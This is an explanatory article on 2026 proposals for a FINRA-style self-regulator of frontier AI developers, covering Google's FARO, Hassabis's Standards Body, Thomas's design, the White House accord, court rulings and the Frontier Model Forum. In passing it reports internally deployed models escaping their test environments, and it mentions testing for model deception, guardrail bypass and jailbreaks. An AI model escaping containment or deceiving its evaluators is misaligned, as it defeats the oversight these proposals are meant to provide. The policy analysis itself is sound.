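# A FINRA-style self-regulatory organization for AI developers

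## What FINRA is and how the idea reached AI policy

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms in the United States. The firms fund it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. A body of this kind is usually called a self-regulatory organization (SRO). In 2026, a law student, Google, the head of Google's AI laboratory and, for a few weeks in the summer, people inside the Trump administration proposed an SRO for frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. None of these proposals has yet produced a regulator. As of early December 2026, the closest thing to one is a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies. The accord's first deadlines are at the end of the month.

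### How FINRA works

The main difference between FINRA and a trade association is that a brokerage firm cannot leave FINRA and stay in business. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, illustrates this by comparing FINRA with stock exchanges, which are also SROs. A company listing its shares can choose between the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, which have different rules, but a broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities for its customers or on its own account) can register only with FINRA. Its individual brokers must register there too. According to Thomas, FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's, funded by industry fees. Since virtually every securities trade has a broker-dealer on at least one side, FINRA's rules affect nearly the whole market.

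Those rules cover ethical conduct, employee supervision, recordkeeping, fraud, money laundering and much else. FINRA drafts them and files them with the SEC. Minor or uncontroversial changes take effect immediately, but the public has 60 days to comment on them, and the SEC can reverse them during that time. Wholesale revisions take effect only after public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months.

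FINRA also monitors and examines its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. A firm can appeal the decision first within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

Besides approving rules and hearing appeals, the SEC decides who may sit on an SRO's board, and it currently requires a majority of directors to come from outside the industry. After a 1994 scandal over how dealers quoted share prices, it demanded more varied boards, with seats for the public. The SEC can also enforce the law itself, so it may still act against a firm that FINRA leaves alone.

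So much supervision is required because the private nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional rule, bars private bodies from exercising government power without an agency's control. Thomas therefore gives the supervising agency final authority over both rules and punishments in his AI version. AI companies could form an association and write standards now, but its fines would carry the force of federal law only if a statute authorized the association and an agency supervised it.

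### Four problems with regulating AI

Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, published his article on 29 April 2026 in *Lawfare*, an online journal of law and national security. He argues that any regulator of frontier AI faces four problems, and that a supervised SRO can deal with all of them.

He begins with competition. A company that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may then lose the investors who would have funded the next model. Anthropic gave up a safety guarantee for new releases, explaining that commitments by one company made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI cut its testing time before release. No company can solve this alone, and companies that agree to be more careful may be breaking antitrust law. FINRA's members can coordinate on standards of conduct without antitrust liability because Congress wrote the SRO structure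 into statute. Membership is compulsory, so every competitor bears the same costs.

Another problem is that only the companies know enough to judge their systems. Training data, training methods and safety test results are trade secrets, and some of the relevant knowledge exists only in employees' heads. Outside experts could interpret this information if they had access, but government pay scales and hiring rules make such experts hard to recruit and keep. An SRO funded by fees can pay market wages. Thomas also proposes that the laboratories lend the SRO researchers to sit on the technical committees that write audit rules. These researchers would bring the needed knowledge, but their careers are with the companies being audited. This is the strongest reason to worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates.

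Thomas also addresses speed, remarking that a framework that suited GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. He proposes FINRA's two-speed procedure, in which updates to benchmarks and testing protocols take effect at once and larger changes follow in months. A few months is quick for a legislature but slow for this industry, so most of the advantage must come from the fast track, and much depends on which changes count as "minor". A new test threshold can decide whether a model that cost billions of dollars goes on sale, and a company whose model falls short is likely to find the change controversial.

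The last problem is irreparable harm. The threat of a lawsuit restrains a company only if it expects to be around to pay. After a catastrophe it would have nowhere near enough money, and because it knows this in advance, it will discount the risk. Thomas concludes that the checks have to come before release. The analogy with finance is weakest here, because the powers he describes FINRA using mostly apply to firms that are already trading. An AI SRO would also need the power to hold back a product until it passes a test, and drug approval and aircraft certification are closer precedents for that.

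Only the argument about competition depends wholly on compulsory membership. A voluntary body could still hire good people, revise its tests quickly and look at models before release, but it could not stop a race, because the developer most willing to cut corners is also the one most likely to stay out. Thomas therefore wants Congress to create a new supervising agency and require every company above certain thresholds (he suggests computing power, revenue and research spending) to join. The SRO would be the Frontier Model Forum, an existing voluntary association of AI companies. The proposals that industry made later in the year did not start with compulsory membership.

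### From an article to a draft order

Until the spring, the Trump administration had mostly left AI companies alone. Then Anthropic released Mythos, a model whose skill at hacking alarmed officials and business leaders. In June the president issued an executive order on AI. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that the order asks companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Within about two weeks, the administration issued a much blunter export-control order that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models. According to a Bloomberg account carried by Claims Journal, this led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

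Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return, with no established rules or procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment, so it made significant changes to its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request and at first offered it only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model publicly in July, after further negotiation and testing with the Commerce Department. Both companies complained that the government's demands were out of proportion to the safety issues officials had found. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the libertarian R Street Institute, thought the motive was partly political. In the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he described an administration whose first priority had apparently become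 "taking down Anthropic".

An SRO looked better to the companies after this because the alternative had changed from freedom to an order that could arrive overnight, while an SRO would offer a published rulebook and a right of appeal. But the idea predated June, even inside the industry. Google published a white paper on 25 June proposing a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO). Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, summarized it as an independent, industry-backed body under federal oversight that would set safety standards and verify voluntary audits. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, said he had spent months preparing the ground for a similar plan.

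He published that plan on 14 July, in an essay called "A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age". His Standards Body would follow FINRA's model. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, and testing would become a condition of sale in the US once the tests had been shown to work. He told Axios that he wanted the body operating before the end of the year, and he called the treatment of Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call". *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk each called it thoughtful, and that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and generally an opponent of tech regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for something stronger, a public agency like the Federal Aviation Administration with power to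 block unsafe models.

On Friday, 17 July, three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was weighing its own plan for an AI regulator, according to PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The new body would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. Its backers hoped to satisfy both Wall Street firms that feared AI-driven cyberattacks and AI companies tired of improvised decisions. Both groups would help set the standards.

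Bloomberg could not establish what tests the body would run, who would pay for it or exactly what the SEC would do. The uncertainty about the SEC's role matters because the agency relies on its knowledge of securities firms to judge FINRA's rules, and it has no comparable history with AI models. In July, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sold shares to the public. Thomas had proposed a new agency that could draw on the expertise of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models.

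On 23 July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that industry and the administration might soon agree on a FINRA-style body. Officials drafted an executive order to create an SRO for the companies with the most advanced models and circulated it inside the administration. The order then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, which relied on two people who had seen a draft. Hess (2026) relayed the same news on 28 August in *US still pinning down AI approach*.

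The reason it stalled is not publicly settled, but divisions within the administration are a likely explanation. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bessent and Wiles favored some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael of the Pentagon feared that new rules would slow development or protect the leading companies from competition. In September, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had advised Trump against an industry standards body. On 25 September Trump announced that Bessent would stay at the Treasury and not become his AI czar. Even a signed order would not have been the statute that Thomas's argument requires.

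The administration went ahead with reviews of models before release instead. An official told CBS News that it had completed its framework for these reviews (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). By early October the Commerce Department had managed reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Curi reported. The process is voluntary on paper, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system. He pointed out in mid-October that the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. FINRA's procedure would at least have let the public see the rule and given them a chance to object to it.

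Meanwhile, OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and credited Hassabis with the idea. Two days earlier, Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, had accused the big American laboratories of using safety as a cover for forming a "cartel". The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports both positions. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the body would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that the idea drew on FINRA. The three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The lack of oversight makes Gomez's complaint much harder to answer,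 because FINRA's defenders can point to an agency that reviews its rules and can strike down those that shut out competitors, and this body would have no such agency.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cyberattack and biology, and for models that break into computer systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should check it again, and an independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the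 faults get fixed. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The two-page text had no dates. These came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the timetable. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task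 force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish any work.

| Feature | FINRA | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerage firms | Six companies, by choice |
| Rules | One rulebook under SEC control | Minimum internal standards at each company, plus regular meetings on best practices |
| Inspection | FINRA's own examiners | An internal team and an auditor whom the company hires |
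| Independent oversight | Majority of FINRA's board, with the SEC above it | A committee of each company's own board |
| Penalties | Fines, restitution, suspension, permanent bars | None |
| Appeals | FINRA, then the SEC, then federal court | None |

Like an SRO, the accord provides for self-inspection and has the beginnings of common standards, but it has no organization to carry them out. An outside auditor who finds a serious fault reports it to a committee of the client's board, and no rule obliges the other five companies or the government to act on it. The accord also lacks the antitrust protection that FINRA gets from Congress, although it calls for competitors to meet and agree on how to run their businesses.

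Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, and others in the administration answer the charge that all this is too weak by pointing to securities law. They believe outside audits and direct reports to a board expose a company to severe legal consequences, comparable to those of ordinary government oversight. They have a point, since directors who read a damning audit and do nothing are in a poor position if shareholders later sue. But securities law protects investors, and an unsafe model can do most of its damage to people who own no shares. The law also applies largely after the loss, which Thomas thought unacceptable for catastrophic risks.

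The accord's signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law or regulation. The task force has 120 days to prepare its recommendations, and Kupor told Axios in October that one outcome might be to divide AI regulation among several federal agencies. An SRO could exist under that arrangement, but it would be less clear which agency would approve its rules and hear appeals.

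## Membership, safety rules and testing before release

Three plans for an AI SRO have enough detail to compare. Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) introduced the FARO. Less than three weeks later, Hassabis described his Standards Body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Thomas (2026) followed on 30 July with *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, which fills in much of what the other two left out, including who could overrule the SRO. All three plans combine industry funding with federal supervision. They differ on who decides which companies belong, and on whether to examine the models or the companies' procedures.

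| | FARO | Standards Body | Thomas's SRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership line at the start | 10^26 training operations | Benchmark scores | 10^26 training operations |
| Who sets the later line | A federal standards agency or the FARO | The Standards Body | The supervising agency |
| Check before release | The company attests that it followed its own safety framework | Outside review, voluntary at first | Compulsory safety tests, even for models in internal use |
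| Other checks | Yearly audit by an outside firm | Work with developers on flaws found after release | Audits by SRO staff, from data selection to monitoring after release |
| Supervising agency | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another | Not named | A new agency built from CAISI |

### Who has to join

Thomas would begin membership with any organization that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 floating point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of training. Only a handful of models on the market exceed this threshold. Google would start from the same number, which other regulations already use as a placeholder. The threshold is attractive because a developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, and so can tell whether the rules cover a model without testing it.

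Neither wants to keep the computing-power threshold for long. It measures the scale of training rather than what the model can do, and Google considers it both too broad and too narrow. Google's Kent Walker said on the *Scaling Laws* podcast in July (Frazier and Walker, 2026) that smaller models are becoming more capable, so a threshold based on size misses more and more of them. Hassabis leaves computing power out altogether.

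Google and Hassabis would both measure capability instead. Google would look at whether a model can meaningfully facilitate cyberattacks or give expert-level help in creating dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tools. Hassabis would set minimum scores on a collection of benchmarks (standardized tests) and update them as AI improves. If those scores rise with the field, a model that can help with a cyberattack will drop out of the regime once enough better models exist. Google's test would still cover that model, which is as dangerous as before.

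With either version, someone has to run initial tests on a model to find out whether it needs further testing, and a developer that doesn't want to join has little reason to run them thoroughly. Hassabis hopes developers will want to be called Frontier Labs because the label would carry "significant prestige". That may work while membership is mostly an honor, but it is less likely to once membership can delay a product.

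Thomas would have the supervising agency set the membership threshold, with the SRO only advising, because membership determines both who pays for the rules and who votes on them. Established companies could otherwise set the threshold to suit themselves. The agency could also designate a company that had plainly arranged its affairs to stay just below it. This is safer than Hassabis's plan, in which the Standards Body chooses its own benchmarks. Thomas also wants startups to be members so that they have a say, and he thinks the cost of taking part is trivial next to the cost of frontier-scale computing. That is true of a startup that has paid for 10^26 operations, but it will be less true under a capability test, which could cover a company that built a powerful model cheaply.

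### Foreign and open-weight models

Hassabis would apply his tests to frontier models from any country, including open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Only Thomas explains how this might work. Foreign companies would have to follow the SRO's rules but would get no votes or board seats. Their staff could not obtain the security clearances that sensitive cyber and biological tests require, and Congress would never let a Chinese company test the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Thomas points out that foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they did not help write.

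The SRO could not easily punish a developer abroad, so the law would bind American cloud hosts, resellers and companies that build products on foreign models. They could not offer a foreign model until the SRO had certified the US version. Developers of open-weight models have no reason to seek a certificate, so the supervising agency would keep a registry of these models and test candidates at public expense. If a model failed, whoever submitted it could propose a fix and pay for another test. A business using a registered model would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards.

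Thomas admits that a determined individual will get around all this, but he argues that businesses account for most of the use and "much of the risk". Some of the remaining risk comes from people who want a weapon, and they will not sign attestations. So for open-weight models, the registry protects better against careless companies than against criminals.

Google and Thomas both hope that countries will eventually recognize each other's approvals. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept standards from an industry-funded American body. The three would reserve seats for allied governments from the start.

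### Testing models and auditing companies

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would share a model with the Standards Body up to 30 days before release, the same period as in Trump's June order. Working with federal agencies and the national laboratories, the body would test for dangerous skills in cyberattack, biology and other fields. It would also test for deception and attempts to bypass safety guardrails, and check for good practices, such as having models reason in words that people can read. Review would be voluntary until the protocol had proved "effective and robust". Hassabis does not say who would make that judgment, which would change the review from advice to a licensing requirement.

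The body would update its tests about once a quarter and retire those that had become too easy. At first it would write them in consultation with the developers. Later it would build its own and keep them secret, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them without making it any safer. If passing became compulsory before the secret tests were ready, companies could get a license to sell their models by passing tests they had helped to write.

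Google would begin with the companies' procedures. Each frontier developer would publish a safety framework stating which levels of risk call for which precautions, how it protects unreleased models from theft or tampering, how it would respond to an incident and who at the company is in charge. Once a year, a professional audit firm would check whether the company had followed its framework. Before releasing a substantially new model, the company would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework. Substantive audits, in which outsiders measure the models against common technical standards, would begin once such standards exist. National security agencies would meanwhile get early access to the most sensitive models.

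An audit of this kind can catch a company that breaks its promises, but a company that promises little will pass easily. The auditors would see a predefined set of documents. The company could respond to their findings and plan its corrections before the report became final, and the report would then go confidentially to the FARO. Customers and rival companies would not learn who had failed, though there are good reasons not to publish security flaws. Developers release models every few months, so a company could start selling several between audits with only its own word that it had followed its framework.

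Thomas wants both tests and audits, and he would also test models that a company uses only internally. Google and Hassabis tie their checks on individual models to release, so those checks would miss models that are never released. Yet the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to recent incidents in which internally deployed models escaped their test environments.

The tests may not be good enough to support a legal decision. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in their Council on Foreign Relations article that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Once models reach the top of a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them. Evaluators do not report how uncertain their results are. A certificate describes a model on one day, but the system keeps changing. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and Tabassi the chief AI adviser at the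 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and neither opposes testing. All three would certify companies' processes and continuous monitoring instead of single models, and would state plainly that early results are provisional.

For the first few years, this approach is closer to Google's plan than to Hassabis's. Walker, too, told Frazier that there was no consensus yet on what the standard should be. But the three authors also insist on guaranteed access to models, including models a company has not deployed. Outside evaluators currently get access at the company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement.

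Immature tests are still useful if regulators give failures more weight than passes. If a test shows that a model helps someone design a pathogen, the model is dangerous even if the science of testing is young. A pass is weaker evidence because the testers may have asked only the wrong questions. It would be reasonable to hold back a model that fails, but not to tell the public that a model is safe because it passed.

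Some results would also be secret. The same authors note that an AI evaluator would soon produce national security assets, which no FINRA examination has ever done, and that foreign spies would badly want to infiltrate it. They propose public ratings, more detailed findings for the developer alone, and classified reports on the most dangerous capabilities.

### Writing the rules and choosing a supervisor

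Thomas worries that an SRO left to itself will write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. His remedy combines powers that regulators hold in electricity and finance. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the power grid's SRO to propose a standard on a particular matter, but it cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The SEC can change an SRO's rules itself. In Thomas's plan, the supervising agency would request a rule on a given topic by a statutory deadline, the SRO's technical staff would draft it, and the board would approve it and send it to the agency. If the SRO failed to respond adequately, the agency would impose its own rule. Companies would much rather write the rule themselves, so this threat should usually be enough to get an adequate response.

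A politicized agency might use the same power to take over the drafting. Thomas therefore proposes that the statute limit the subjects on which the agency can edit, require public comment on its requests, require it to give reasons for its decisions, and let courts settle disputes.

He also wants the agency to approve every new rule. In April he had relied on FINRA's fast track for minor changes to keep pace with AI. Each of Hassabis's quarterly updates would have to wait for government approval, unless a revised test doesn't count as a new rule.

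The agency's threat to write a rule is credible only if it could write a good one. Google would accept Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another department as the supervisor. The plan that Bessent helped develop reportedly named the SEC, which has more experience supervising SROs than any other agency but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge tests for cyber or biological threats. Thomas also objects to every other candidate, because Treasury is remote from the technology, Energy has no regulatory culture, and Commerce tends to favor industry. A new independent agency would have the cleanest start but might take years to set up.

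He settles on Commerce because CAISI is already there. The part of CAISI that evaluates models before release and coordinates with other agencies would become the new supervisor, separate from NIST, which is not a regulator. NIST would keep CAISI's work on standards, international coordination and the capabilities of foreign adversaries.

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that it is unconstitutional to protect the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from being dismissed at will by the president. Until then, there was a strong argument for an independent commission, whose members would have had this protection. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026) explains that the decision overruled a precedent from 1935. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the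 decision probably applies to commission-style agencies that issue binding regulations, adjudicate claims or bring cases in federal court.

Thomas concludes that the agency should be chosen for its expertise, and that independence has to come from the SRO's private board, which the president cannot dismiss. But the agency can rewrite the board's rules, and the president can dismiss the head of the agency, so a president who disliked a rule could still change it through the agency.

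### How much power a private body may hold

Congress could not simply free the SRO from the agency's supervision, because the private nondelegation doctrine requires a private body to work as the supervising agency's subordinate, under its "authority and surveillance". The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, restated this test in June 2026 in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*. The case concerns a private authority that writes and enforces national rules for thoroughbred racing under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

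In 2022 the same court had struck down the racing law because the FTC could not question the authority's policy choices. The FTC had said it lacked the power to do so when people objected to a rule about horseshoes. Congress then let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, in language borrowed from the law on the SEC and FINRA. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended law accept its rule-writing provisions, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026). An AI SRO should be fairly safe when it writes rules if a federal agency has the same power to change them. But Congress could not protect the SRO from politics by tightly restricting that power, since the law would then have the same defect the court found in 2022.

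The legal basis for enforcement is much less secure. In its June ruling, the Fifth Circuit held that the racing authority may not investigate, search, fine and sue without the FTC's approval. The FTC can review a penalty only after investigators have searched the barn, and by then the penalty may already be in force. The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite result in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) reported that the court found the FTC has final authority over enforcement as well as rules. The Eighth Circuit had also upheld the law, in 2024, but by July it had not issued the new opinion that the Supreme Court's intervention in these cases required.

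The Fifth Circuit put its ruling on hold, and the racing authority planned to take the case to the Supreme Court. Oklahoma and other states had already asked the justices to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. The docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026) shows that their opponents had until 28 August to respond.

FINRA is in a stronger legal position than the racing authority. According to FBT Gibbons's summary of the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, cancel its registration and remove its directors, while the FTC has no such powers over the racing authority. Thomas would let the agency supervising his proposed SRO enforce the rules directly and punish the SRO if it neglected its duties. He would let only the board remove its members, to protect them from the president, but this gives up one of the powers that make FINRA easier to defend.

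On 22 November 2024, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the D.C. Circuit barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm through an expedited proceeding before the SEC had a chance to review the decision in full. The law firm Stradley notes that the ruling was preliminary and fairly narrow, based on the brokerage's likely success under the nondelegation doctrine and the irreparable harm of expulsion. The judges agreed on this ruling but split 2–1 over FINRA's broader authority, according to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024).

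Postponing an expulsion leaves a brokerage firm in business a little longer, but applying the same principle to AI could put a model on the market while the agency considers whether it is safe. Congress would have to decide whether the developer must wait for the agency's decision before releasing the model, and a long wait could cost the developer a lot of money. The Cato Institute suggests fixed deadlines for the agency's review and a rule on whether a company may deploy a model with interim safeguards during an appeal.

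Some lawyers think that no amount of supervision would be enough. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026), written for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, argues that FINRA itself violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause. The paper reasons that people who exercise executive power must be officers appointed by the president, usually with the Senate's consent, or in another way the clause allows, and that nobody at FINRA is appointed in any of these ways. Cato's Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, also argues that directors of a private body with government power must be appointed in the same way as federal officers. If they are right, Thomas's independent board is legally impossible.

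The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument for the racing authority, which is not a government entity under current Supreme Court precedent. The *Alpine* majority did not decide the question for FINRA. The trial court in the racing case stressed that the government neither created the authority nor appointed its directors. Thomas's SRO would be more vulnerable to this argument, because he suggests that the statute might name the first independent directors.

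The Cato Institute's main objection is that the approvals and appeals that make a private regulator accountable also make it slow, though speed was a large part of the reason for having one. This objection would apply even if the courts upheld the whole arrangement. In the early years of securities regulation, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted the government to hold its power in reserve, like a shotgun behind the door, and hoped it would never be used. Congress greatly expanded the SEC's control in 1975, and self-regulation has since become increasingly like federal administration.

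Cato would divide the work among several smaller bodies, each under an agency that knows the field, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biological risks. CAISI would set common thresholds and minimum tests. A federal agency would issue any order to disclose information, punish a company or block a model, or would promptly review the order before it took effect. Keeping coercive power with the government would answer much of the Fifth Circuit's concern. Dividing regulation by subject is less convincing, because a single frontier model can have all the dangerous skills, and its developer would have to satisfy several regulators. Cato also names no agency to handle the risk that developers lose control of a model.

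Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, takes the case for delegation seriously but considers it incomplete. In his abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he accepts that the government lacks expertise and moves too slowly, and that other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than they trust the US government. But he warns that audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly and faces constitutional barriers, and that its advocates may not fully acknowledge these problems. On the podcast, he asked Walker how a FARO would avoid becoming another slow bureaucracy. Walker agreed that its designers should learn from existing bodies but described no mechanism to prevent this.

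Thomas's answer is mostly practical. He concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency industry funding, faster procedures and salaries of about $1 million for engineers. But he argues that it has never done so, while it has repeatedly given SROs these advantages. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article published by George Washington University, adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have made agency rules easier to challenge, and therefore favors self-regulation with federal support. This legal argument supports voluntary standards better than it supports Thomas's SRO, whose rules would need an agency's approval and could well face the same challenges.

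Until Congress acts, Thomas would have the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The developers would form a provisional SRO and submit its testing guidelines to CAISI, and the government could then refuse to buy from companies that ignored the approved standards. Voluntary tests raise far fewer constitutional problems than mandatory ones, but a developer willing to give up federal contracts could still release a model without testing it.

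## The Frontier Model Forum and California's SB 813

Parts of an AI SRO already exist. The largest developers have had an association for safety work, the Frontier Model Forum, since 2023. In September 2026 California enacted SB 813, under which the state will approve private organizations to assess AI systems. Unlike FINRA membership for brokerage firms, participation in either is voluntary for developers.

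### What the Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, the usual category for trade associations, although its *Our mission* states that it does not lobby. Member fees fund it, and each member has a representative on the board. Four of the six directors listed in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) work in policy or public affairs at their companies, and none comes from outside the industry. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, compared with FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion.

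The Forum cannot inspect anyone on such a budget, and most of its work is writing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026, on subjects such as outside assessments and the security of AI agents. Some could become the first draft of a rulebook. A brief from May 2025 describes an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological capabilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Another sorts the results of biological safety tests by whether developers should publish them, show them only to trusted experts or keep them private. An SRO would need rules on both matters, but the Forum can only make recommendations.

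The Frontier Model Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that the four founding companies and several philanthropists paid for. One grant produced the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. The Forum planned to try the same with frontier developers outside its membership. The update gives no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how much the companies share or what they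 hold back.

The Frontier Model Forum's admission criteria explain much of how it differs from an SRO. According to the Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must have published guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, and its review process must be able to delay or suspend a release. It must also promise three years of financial support. The Forum thus selects developers that already take precautions, while an SRO exists largely to regulate those that don't. In April 2026, Thomas counted Elon Musk's xAI as the only major frontier laboratory that was not a member.

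Thomas called the Forum a "proto-SRO" because it already coordinates risk management among most of the companies that an SRO would regulate. In his example of what the Forum could do with statutory authority, a model scores above a set threshold on the Forum's test for biological risk, and the developer must submit the results of further tests before release. If the results are poor, the developer must fix the model or withhold it. If it releases the model anyway, the Forum can suspend the model and impose a fine with the force of federal law, and the supervising agency can go to court if the Forum does nothing. Today the Forum can recommend a threshold, but it cannot require further tests, suspend models or impose fines, and no agency supervises it.

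Three of the Forum's six members are planning a separate standards body, The Information reported in September. Meta probably would not have supported such a plan inside the Forum, since Zuckerberg had advised Trump against an industry standards body. A new organization can exclude reluctant companies, but it will then have no authority over them.

### Antitrust law and the Defense Production Act

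The Forum's members could try to bind one another by contract, without waiting for Congress. But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit what they sell, so a private safety agreement tends to become legally riskier as it becomes more effective. Sharing information about jailbreaks is fairly safe legally, because each company remains free to release what it likes. A promise to hold back any model that fails a common test is much riskier, because rivals would be agreeing to delay their products.

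On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, because executives can share an opinion without coordinating. But if the companies set up a joint body with rules about releases, a plaintiff would no longer have to prove that an agreement existed. The dispute would be over whether the safety benefits justified delaying releases.

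Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, because an overly broad exemption could protect an agreement to keep prices high or new competitors out. But guidance only tells companies what the government is likely to prosecute, and does not stop customers from suing, as they did in September.

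Thomas wants Congress to write an exception for safety coordination into the statute that creates the SRO. Until then, Thomas proposes a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. This law is attractive because it would exempt the developers who formed the provisional SRO from antitrust liability. Thomas expects developers to join early because the first participants would shape norms that a later statute would probably keep.

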